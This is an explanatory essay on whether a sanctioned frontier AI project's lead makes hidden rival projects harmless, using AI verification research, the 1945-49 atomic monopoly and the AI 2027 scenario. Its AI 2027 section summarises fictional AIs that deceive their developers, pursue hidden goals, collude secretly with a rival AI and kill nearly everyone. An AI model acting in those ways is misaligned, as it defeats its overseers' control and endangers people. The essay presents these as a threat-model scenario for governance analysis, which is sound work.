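# Whether a Sanctioned AI Project's Lead Makes Secret Rival Projects Harmless

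## The argument that a large lead makes secret AI projects harmless

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Most of the drafts focus on hardware, because training a frontier system takes thousands of specialized chips and several months, and inspectors can count and watch the chips. These agreements would allow some AI development and forbid or limit the rest. A sanctioned project is one that an agreement, or the coalition of governments behind it, permits and oversees. A clandestine project, also called covert or secret, is one that its owners hide from that oversight.

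Proposals differ on what the sanctioned side should look like. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, wanted the United States and its democratic allies to lead in AI and to use that position for global security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a joint megaproject of the United States and its allies that would carry out frontier training runs, backed by a rule that denies advanced chips to states without certified regulation. Under Plan A, a US-China agreement that the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommended in July 2026, existing companies would keep training models in data centers that both governments audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, so the sanctioned "project" would be a supervised industry. On the clandestine side, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers any party that secretly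 continues prohibited development while an agreement is in force.

No inspection system is guaranteed to find every such party. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must check both that the declared uses of large-scale computing power follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second check includes showing that nobody has a hidden data center. A cheat will target the weakest check, so the whole regime is roughly as good as that check. Baker and colleagues do not expect certainty, and they give 90 percent as an example of a confidence level that might be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that against active concealment inspectors could not rule out hidden clusters equal to 10,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International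 Agreements About AI Development*, aim instead for verification that makes violations harder by orders of magnitude, for instance by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long.

An inspectorate that met this goal would still leave some slow violators at work. One argument is that they would hardly matter if the sanctioned side were far enough ahead.

### The argument in premises

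1. The sanctioned project has more capable AI than any clandestine project, because it has more of what AI development requires.
2. With that AI, the leader can (a) detect a lagging project, by setting better systems to work on satellite images, purchase records and intercepted messages; (b) outcompete it, so that whatever the hidden project builds meets something stronger; or (c) disable it, by hacking, sabotage or force.
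3. Therefore a violator that escapes detection does little harm.
4. Therefore inspectors need not find every hidden project, and detection can be imperfect.

Of the three abilities in the second premise, detecting and disabling are no use against a project that the leader never finds, which is the kind of project the third step is about. For a violator that stays hidden, the argument relies on outcompeting alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists the means a state could use to disable a rival's AI project: insiders who tamper with the model or its training data, hackers who quietly degrade a training run, and, as a last resort, attacks on data centers. The list begins with espionage, since saboteurs have to know their target. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a state may believe its opponent is training its best system in one particular data center when the opponent has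 in fact begun to hide its work. Better detection still helps by shortening the time for which projects stay hidden.

Deterrence is a separate argument for accepting imperfect detection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI, each of which can cheat. In its illustrative example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to a country, a secret advance that the rival does not answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. Suppose the rival has a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret advance in time, and would respond by resuming the race. The expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement. So a chance of exposure of about one in three is enough to remove the temptation. But at that level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. The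 argument from a lead is about what happens in those cases, rather than whether anyone will cheat.

### What sets a project's speed

The first premise is that the leader has more of what AI development requires, usually listed as chips, algorithms and data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, calls these the "AI triad". Chips supply the computing power, or compute, for training systems, running them and doing the experiments that lead to the next ones. Algorithms are the methods, and improving them, known as algorithmic progress, yields a more capable system from the same compute. Data is the material a system learns from. MIRI mostly counts data under algorithms because it regards collecting and generating good data as a matter of method.

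The first input is usually measured in H100-equivalents, so that projects with different hardware can be compared. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines the unit as AI-relevant compute measured by its processing performance relative to one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer chip with three times the performance counts as three. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents, which would perform around 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, would have 1/270 of that compute. At the same rate per H100-equivalent, it would need about 74 years to match that training run.

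That figure overstates the leader's advantage in two ways. First, research does not slow down in proportion to the shortage of chips. Gan's model assumes that quadrupling the chips given to research only doubles its pace. On that assumption, a project with 1/270 of the leader's chips does research at about one-sixteenth of the leader's speed if both have equally capable AI to help. Gan does not estimate this relationship from data, but a less-than-proportional slowdown is plausible.

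The larger problem is that methods spread. "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't", as one of Plan A's authors wrote in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*. A hidden project can read what the leader publishes and perhaps steal what it does not. It can also make its own discoveries. MIRI cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations had needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, although testing an idea at full scale takes far more, which is somewhat reassuring. The first premise is therefore strong for chips but much weaker for algorithms. The real size of the lead depends on how much of the leader's advantage lies in hardware that nobody can copy.

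### Relative and absolute harm

Suppose all the same that the lead is real. Whether it makes a hidden project harmless depends on the kind of harm.

Relative harm is harm that a rival's AI can do only if it is strong compared with everyone else's. Suppose a hidden project builds a military AI that plans operations and steers drones but is some years behind the leader's. Its owners could probably still hurt a neighbor that had little or no AI. But if they attacked the leader or anyone under the leader's protection, their outdated system would face a better one. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a technological and other advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. By definition, a project cannot have that advantage while it trails the leader.

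The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario that sets out Plan A. In the discussion after its release, one of its authors wrote that a covert project with some 100,000 chips "doesn't really confer much geostrategic advantage" in that scenario, because the sanctioned side has so much more. The author thought the same project might confer an advantage in a world where governments had dismantled the chip industry, where everyone else would be weaker.

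Absolute harm is harm that an AI can do once it passes a fixed level of ability, whoever is ahead. The standard example is an AI that can help design a pathogen. Suppose a clandestine project reaches this level three years after a sanctioned one. By then the clandestine system is obsolete and the leader's is far better at biology, but the pathogen that the clandestine system can help design is no less dangerous. Baker and colleagues similarly note that a state that carefully regulates its own AI may still face the same hazards from the AI of states that do not.

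Loss of control is another absolute harm, since a lagging project can lose control of its AI as easily as a leading one, and perhaps more easily. A leader can threaten the people who run a secret project, but it may have no way to deter an AI that escapes human control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats and weighs costs, and that a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to respond in that way.

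The argument holds for absolute harm only with the added premise that the leader's defenses work and are in place before the lagging project reaches the dangerous level. Against a pathogen, those defenses might be vaccines, better indoor air filtration and screening of synthetic DNA orders. The leader's better AI could well speed up all of these, but people still have to build, approve and install them before they protect anyone.

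*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when developers should hold back the release of AI models, states the timing condition exactly. Selected defenders receive a new model at time zero and finish deploying protection at a random time T_P. An adversary acquires the capability independently at time T_S, and the developer releases the model publicly at a scheduled time τ. The head start is useful only if T_P comes before both T_S and τ. With a hidden project and no public release, the condition reduces to T_P < T_S. If both times follow exponential distributions, meaning that an event that hasn't happened yet is equally likely to happen in any given month, the defenders finish first with probability μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ is the rate at which adversaries succeed.

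In a model where defenses take one year on average and the hidden project takes three, the defenders finish first 75 percent of the time. If the hidden project takes ten years on average, they finish first 91 percent of the time. A longer lead improves the odds, but a 9 percent chance of losing is still high when the harm is on the scale of a pandemic. The model overstates the defenders' chances, because it leaves out defenses that fail and capabilities that leak from the selected recipients. It also considers only one adversary at a time. Additional hidden projects hardly matter for relative harm as long as they all trail, but each one adds another chance of disaster when the harm is absolute.

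Cyberattacks fall somewhere between the two kinds. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that attackers who obtain advanced AI hacking tools before defenders do could match or exceed WannaCry and NotPetya, the 2017 attacks that did billions of dollars in damage. This is relative harm, but it depends on the attackers' lead over the hospitals and power companies they target, which may be years behind the leading laboratory in adopting its tools. The lead that matters for preventing these harms is therefore that of the slowest important defender. The same work expects even government agencies that specialize in cyber defense to adopt AI slowly in some cases, because of bureaucracy and security checks before deployment.

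### Size, duration and readiness

"Far enough ahead" can also mean several things that don't always go together. The size of a lead is how far apart two projects are now, in time, in compute or in what their systems can do. Its duration is how long the leader would stay in front. Gan distinguishes the two. In the baseline example, the follower is six months behind, meaning that the leader had the follower's present abilities six months ago. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it initially makes 81 percent of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes.

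Even if both sides pause and the gap between them stays fixed, a follower that cheats can close it faster as the world's stock of chips grows. In one scenario, that stock doubles every six months. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, one that cheats a year later needs 8.6, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact values. Uncertainty about how long a lead will last can also matter politically. According to an article in War on the Rocks, warning arrangements between Washington and Beijing are most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will become durable.

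Being overtaken is not always a disaster, either. In one run of Gan's model, the follower passes a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months, but the leader moves much faster once it restarts and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. How much the loss of the lead matters depends on what the follower could do with its brief advantage, so the distinction between relative and absolute harm applies here too.

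The argument also depends on the leader's readiness to use its lead, which takes both speed and will. In Gan's model, the leader has to discover the secret advance and put its response into effect within the follower's catch-up time, so a discovery ten months after a breakout is in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. The leader responds by resuming its own development, which means a race and a higher risk of catastrophe for everyone. Gan shows that a government will do this only if the strategic position it recovers, weighted by the chance of surviving the race, is worth more than the extra cost and danger. In the example, which sets the chance of catastrophe in an open race at 40 percent, the weighted position is worth more, by 1.2 to 0.8.

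If that chance is above about 53 percent and everything else stays the same, the leader does better to tolerate the cheating. This is a problem for the argument because the governments most likely to sign a strict agreement are the ones that think a race very dangerous, and by this arithmetic their threat to resume it is the least believable. Other responses, such as sabotage, would have different downsides, but the leader would still have to be willing to accept them.

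A historical or projected lead therefore has to answer several questions before it can stand in for perfect detection:

- How large is the lead, and is it a lead in time, in chips or in what the systems can do?
- How long would it last if the follower kept working, with more chips each year and with methods borrowed from the leader?
- Is the leader ready to use it, meaning able to act before the follower catches up and willing to bear the cost?
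- Which harm is at stake? If the harm needs only a fixed level of ability, will the leader's defenses be in place first, and will they work?

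## The American lead in atomic weapons, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and dropped two more on Japan three weeks later. The Soviet Union, which had been working on its own bomb in secret, tested one on August 29, 1949. For the four years in between, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, knew that a hostile power was trying to build them, and did not stop it. No treaty had approved the American program or banned the Soviet one, so the case does not exactly match a regime with a sanctioned project, but it is still the clearest historical example of a single leader facing a secret rival. American officials considered most of the possible responses, from attacking the Soviet program to giving up the lead in exchange for international control.

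### Few bombs and bad forecasts

For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States had a small number of bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives yearly totals that rise from two in 1945 to 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures for every year.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
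|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two series differ by more than a factor of two for 1945, 1947 and 1948, and neither shows how many bombs were ready to use. The arsenal that the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army in early 1947 probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled.

Officials accepted that the monopoly would end but disagreed about when. The general who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, thought the Soviets would need about twenty years. An American scientist whom Time quoted soon after the war gave other countries two to five. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the formal forecasts of the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became the CIA's analytical branch. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet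 bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 its analysts doubted that there would be one before 1953. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this on August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents about the test, they gave the mid-1953 date again on September 20, three weeks after it.

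The first Soviet bomb arrived ten months before the date American analysts had called the earliest possible and almost four years before the one they thought most likely. Their main mistake was misjudging the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought most of the world's high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium by weight, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. The analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and used those estimates to work out how large a program the country could support.

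Evidence that the estimate was wrong began to arrive in December 1946. A chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 500 kilograms of distilled metallic calcium a day. Chemists can use calcium that pure to extract uranium metal from ore, and Steury knows of no other use for so much of it. Within weeks the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year, and freight papers later showed some of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. That much calcium implied production of as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts trusted their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves over this good information about what the hidden program was consuming. They replied that the reserves could not support such a program, and in June 1947 they gave January 1950 as the earliest possible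 date for a single bomb. Their reserve estimate was poor. The Soviets had been mining deposits in the Urals since 1946 that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of.

### Detecting the test

The United States learned of the Soviet atomic test from radioactive dust. In 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, assigned the air forces to watch for foreign atomic tests, and by the spring of 1949 a provisional network was running routinely. On September 3, five days after the Soviet test, a weather plane landed in Alaska after a flight from Japan, and technicians found radioactive traces on its special filters. All 111 of the network's earlier alerts had turned out to have natural causes. On September 9 the CIA's director wrote to President Truman about abnormal radioactivity in the North Pacific.

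Other aircraft then gathered more samples. The British flew their own missions north of Scotland, and the Navy checked rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington, D.C. Government scientists and contractors worked out from the debris that the device was a plutonium bomb that had exploded in the last days of August. Truman told the public on September 23 in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), adding that the government had always allowed for this. The announcement surprised the Soviet leadership, which did not know that the Americans could detect a test and had kept the test secret to avoid spurring them on.

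Detecting the 1949 Soviet test was impressive, but it revealed only a finished bomb. Western intelligence had known for years that a Soviet program existed. It had located some of the German scientists working on it by opening their letters home, and it knew the names of a few sites, but none of this showed how far the work had got. If Truman had planned to stop the program just before it succeeded, the detection would have come too late.

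### What the spies were worth

Espionage reduced the American lead. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. The most valuable item was the design of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it sustains a chain reaction. The Soviets received the design from two separate sources, which reassured them that it was not American disinformation, and they copied it for their first test. The two most important spies were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who both acted at first out of political conviction. The Soviets also learned from the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the US government published five days after Hiroshima. They used it as a general guide and as a textbook for thousands of engineers.

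The stolen design also undid much of the effort to corner the uranium supply. A simpler bomb needs a rare form of uranium, and separating enough of it from poor ore would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets. The same ore was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs the harder implosion design, which spies supplied. Without the stolen design, the uranium controls might have worked for longer.

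Espionage sped up the Soviet bomb but was not essential to it. Burr estimates that it saved a year or two, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spies. By those estimates, perfect secrecy would have extended the American lead from four years to five or six.

### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

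In September 1945, the Army Air Forces first estimated how many atomic bombs they would need. Planners counted 39 to cripple the 15 most important Soviet cities and 20 for enemy air bases and transport routes, a total of 59. They expected only 48 percent of the bombs that took off to reach their targets, so they set the minimum at 123. Destroying all 66 cities on their list would take 466. Groves (1945), the director of the Manhattan Project, replied in *Atomic Bomb Production* that these numbers were excessive, since a bomb could end a city's usefulness without flattening all of it. By the Department of Energy's count, the arsenal did not pass the planners' minimum until 1949. Most bombers of the time could reach the important Soviet targets only from bases in Europe and Asia, so an attack also depended on allies who would be exposed to any retaliation.

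The American planners admitted that reliable information on the Soviet economy was "extremely scarce". They took population figures from the 1939 census and the areas of some cities from 1927 data. They were also choosing cities that had aircraft factories and refineries, not searching for a secret weapons program. To disable that program, bombers would have had to hit plants deep inside the country, guarded by the security police, and American intelligence had found only some of them.

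American planners expected a war with the Soviet Union to be a long one, fought in Europe. A war plan of December 1948 called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more bombs than the arsenal held that year in either data series. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that such an offensive might kill 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. They did not think it would make the Soviet Union surrender, and they expected it to make most of the population more willing to fight. They also expected it to do little to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe, where few American troops remained. So the United States had a monopoly on a weapon that looked decisive, but it had nothing like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

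American leaders also had moral objections to attacking, which did not depend on military calculations. Truman told officials in July 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In April 1950 the government's main strategy paper, NSC-68, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant, and Truman rejected it publicly that September. The bad forecasts probably made restraint easier, because an administration that expected no Soviet bomb until 1953 had little reason to consider preventive war in 1948.

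### The case for acting first

Some serious people thought this restraint was a mistake. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a realistic United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the ability of any that tried to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the Western powers to press the Soviet Union into joining an international authority while only they had the bomb, and to accept the risk of war if it refused. Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, argued in 1948 that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Soviets had atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking the Soviet Union early.

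They argued mainly that the American advantage was shrinking, so if war with the Soviet Union was likely anyway, an early war in which only one side had atomic bombs would kill far fewer people than a later one in which both did. An ultimatum seemed to them better still, since a government that believed the threat would give way without a war.

The argument depended on war being likely, but the two countries have not fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet test. That does not prove that the danger was small, but it counts against killing millions to avoid it. Even if Stalin had accepted the ultimatum, someone would have had to check, year after year, that no laboratory or reactor was still running in secret anywhere in the largest country on earth, and the West would have had to stay willing to bomb the country if one was.

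### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

By then the US government was working on inspection directly. In January 1946 the secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the analysis to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime weapons laboratory, was the best known of them. On March 16 the consultants delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

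The consultants first considered a ban enforced by inspectors but unanimously rejected it. Making fuel for power and making explosive for bombs involve much the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. Watching a single uranium separation plant might take 300 people, and few good scientists would want the job. Mutual suspicion would give each country a reason to start a secret program. The consultants also thought that inspectors with no other work would fall behind the science and be unable to search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

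The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and license safer reactors to countries and companies. It would also do research, including on atomic explosives. The weapons research was mainly meant to keep the Authority the best-informed body in the field, so that it would be the first to know if some new material or method became dangerous. Its engineers would do much of the inspecting in the course of their work, and they would know more than the people they were visiting.

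If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, secret work would be easier to recognize, because any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owners said it was for. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country might hide one operation, but thought the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large to conceal. The Bitterfeld calcium partly supports them, since the Soviet program did leave traces, though traces help only if analysts believe them.

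The Authority was to lead in knowledge but not in power. The charter would spread the Authority's mines, plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. At most, a token guard would protect each site, and the consultants did not expect it to hold off the host country's army. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would warn other countries, which would have similar plants on their own territory and would start from about the same place. This design gives up two of the supposed benefits of a lead, the ability to outcompete a violator and the ability to disable it, and keeps only the help with detection. The consultants accepted this because they thought the American monopoly would end within five to twenty years anyway. They also thought that a country reluctant to strike first would be at a disadvantage once others had the bomb.

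The transition was less equal. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages and could keep making bombs until some later stage. If the plan broke down during the transition, the American plants would still be on American soil. The consultants offered this to their own government as reassurance, but it gave the Soviet government a reason to distrust the plan.

### What Baruch changed

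Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American proposal. The plan Baruch presented to the United Nations on June 14, 1946 kept most of the Authority but added penalties. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when an adequate system of control, including the penalties, was in force.

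Baruch thought a law without a punishment was worthless. Acheson thought the penalties would only give the Soviets a reason to refuse. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and a voting rule would not change that decision much.

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons, that those with bombs destroy them within three months, and that the veto stay as it was. To Moscow, the Baruch Plan meant letting foreigners survey Soviet territory and take over its uranium at the start, in return for an American promise to disarm at the end. A majority friendly to Washington would judge violations, and the veto was the Soviet Union's only protection against it. In July, during the talks, the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. At the end of the year the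 UN commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further.

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed however it was worded. Stalin had decided in 1945 on an all-out effort to build the bomb, and he had a stolen design. But the Soviet objection to losing the veto was more than a pretext. The United States was asking the Soviet Union to accept punishment by a body that America's friends controlled, while the United States kept its own weapons.

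### What carries over to AI

The mistakes about uranium apply most directly to AI. A regime that limits AI by tracking chips will also estimate how many chips a suspect could have, and its analysts will be tempted to explain away evidence that does not fit. Methods can leak in AI too, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies matter less if progress comes mostly from building larger systems, and more if it depends on ideas that fit on a few pages. A trained model is also a file, so a spy who copies it has the finished product, whereas Fuchs could pass on only instructions for making a bomb.

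Bombs are easier to count than AI capability. A government can say that it has 50 bombs and its rival none, and each bomb can be used only once. A trained AI can run in as many copies as its owner has chips for. Those chips can be counted, but counting them is not enough to tell how capable the system is. A nuclear test also scatters fallout that other countries can detect across an ocean, while a hidden AI developer could finish a dangerous system without any comparable test.

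The larger difference is that a few bombs are enough to matter. At the end of 1951 the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs, while the United States had more than 400 in its arsenal. According to Burr, the first Soviet test had already emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South and helped prompt calls for massive American rearmament. The American lead in numbers was still growing, but it no longer made the Soviet program harmless, because one bomb can destroy a city however many the other side has. This harm is absolute, so the closer parallel in AI is a system that helps someone make a pathogen, not an outdated military system.

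The Acheson-Lilienthal design would be hard to copy for AI. An AI inspectorate would need to know the newest methods, for the same reason the consultants gave for atomic inspectors. A new training technique could let a small cluster do the work of a large one, and inspectors who had not heard of it would look for the wrong thing. But the most advanced AI research may itself produce a system that its developers cannot control, a danger the Authority's weapons laboratory would not have faced in the same way. Spreading data centers among countries could reproduce the strategic balance, as could giving each side the ability to destroy the other's data centers if the agreement fails. A seizure would give less warning, though, because a government that took over an atomic plant would still have had to make bombs, while one that took over a working data center could start using the chips almost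 at once.

The American bombs also did not help the United States find Soviet laboratories or speed up its own research, whereas a leader in AI might use its systems to do both. This is the best reason to think that a lead in AI could be worth more than the American lead in 1945. Better analysis might well have detected the Soviet program earlier, since the CIA already had the Bitterfeld papers, but it would not have changed what Truman was prepared to do about it.

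## AI 2027 and the question of how large a lead must be

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to allow world domination, but he gives no number. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares past technology races between great powers to gauge how long leads usually last. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and its first hydrogen device about nine months after. The United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union did, and its first astronaut less than a month after Yuri Gagarin's flight. The gap was about five years for missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target.

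None of these leads brought world domination. Bostrom thought AI might be different, depending on how long the takeoff from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI lasted. If it took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second one started. If it took decades, several projects would advance together. If it took months or a few years, the result could go either way, because the leading project is usually ahead by about that long.

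In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff, without a sudden jump, could also produce a decisive advantage. In the industrial age, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have defeated them all. If AI makes innovation 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress will take between four months and three years, and companies and governments often keep secrets for that long.

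One objection is that, in a fast-growing economy, a project that hoards its inventions would soon have less money for chips than rivals that sell theirs. But a company can sell access to an AI without revealing how it works, and a government can fund a secret project from taxes. A more serious objection is that a laboratory 30 years ahead in methods still has to rely on present-day factories and weapons, whereas a country 30 years ahead has already built better ones.

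### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every D months, and the follower's capability matches the leader's from L months ago. The leader is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A hundredfold advantage requires a lead of about 6.6 doubling times.

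| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead | Lead needed for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 80 months |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 40 months |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 23 | 13 months |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 512 | 6.6 months |

Capability here means how much useful work an AI gets out of a fixed number of chips. A factor of 64 is like having 64 times as many chips and does not mean that the AI is 64 times as clever.

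*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, uses estimates that AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, and that the doubling time could fall to one or two months once AI does the research. The faster rates come from work on a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI finds better methods, and those methods produce still better AI on the same chips. Progress keeps accelerating as long as the AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Such an explosion could turn a lead that hardly matters into a very large advantage, even if the lead stays the same length in time.

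The formula leaves out at least four things, the first of which is resources. The 2^(L/D) factor measures only the software gap, which must be multiplied by the leader's advantage in chips. The hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents from the first section has 1/270 of the compute of a large American national project. If its software were also two doublings behind, the total gap would be a factor of about 1,080. If its owners stole the leader's software, L would fall to zero, but the factor of 270 would remain.

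Diminishing returns also limit the value of a lead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI development, describes a company running 200,000 copies of an AI that together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. The company's methods improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still need chips and each additional programmer adds less.

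Software progress may also have limits. If ordinary research would reach the limits of a method in 5 to 10 years, research at 100 times the pace would reach them in 18 to 36 days. A follower with similar chips would then reach the same limits L months after the leader, closing the software gap. An explosion could therefore give the leader an enormous advantage that lasts only about as long as the original lead.

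Deployment time therefore matters, because the leader has to turn its software into something that affects its rivals before they catch up. Cyberattacks might take days to prepare, but weapons and medicines need factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that converting a tenth of American car plants could yield 100,000 robots a month, and that a largely robotic economy would double in about a year. By the same formula, a six-month lead in an economy that doubles every year amounts to a factor of 1.4, even if the software doubles every month.

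The last omission is nuclear retaliation, which a rival can threaten however old its AI is.

### How the lead changes in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and a fictional Chinese one called DeepCent. Its five writers based the numbers on trends, war games and expert interviews, then chose what seemed likely to happen next. The scenario therefore offers careful guesses about how a lead might develop, not evidence that it would develop that way.

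In AI 2027, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind at the end of 2025. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, so DeepCent's lag equals about nine months of ordinary research.

In the scenario, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027. Agent-2 has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research, and the theft removes most of the lead. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a single heavily guarded site and cut the site's outside connections.

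DeepCent does not keep up for long, because it has about half of OpenBrain's computing power and OpenBrain soon builds a better model. By August DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic progress 25 times faster, and DeepCent's makes it 10 times faster. At OpenBrain's pace, two months is worth about four years of ordinary research. In mid-2026 DeepCent was six months behind, but that lag was worth only nine months of ordinary research. Although the theft worked as well as a theft could, OpenBrain's advantage in chips restored its lead within six months.

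In the fall, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is deceiving them and working toward goals of its own. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using it, with DeepCent two months behind. The scenario splits into two endings at this decision.

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. By November the lead has grown to three months, and China offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the president agrees. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The successor later makes a secret bargain with China's AI, which its developers have also failed to control. The two build a new AI together, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. The lead is the main reason people give for not stopping, but it gives no protection because the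 danger comes from the leader's own system.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess, and OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 down. It trains a replacement whose reasoning humans can read, but the replacement speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. In November, as the gap narrows, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government power over industry, to transfer most of the chips of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times China's share. By December DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's, but DeepCent has far fewer chips. Sabotage slows DeepCent by 25 percent and later by 40 percent. By February 2028 OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 200, and DeepCent's by a factor of 150.

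OpenBrain can be cautious for a while only because it has a way to regain its lead. A sanctioned project would not have this option if it had already gathered all the chips it could. It would also go a couple of months without a lead it could use to police anyone.

The United States does not disable DeepCent, even with five times as much computing power. The president wants to win outright, but in July 2028 the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty instead. China's AI, which is secretly disloyal to its makers, accepts a minority share of the resources in space. The Chinese government falls in 2030, with help from the AIs, because its own system has betrayed it. No attacker has to destroy its weapons first.

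### What the scenario's writers have revised

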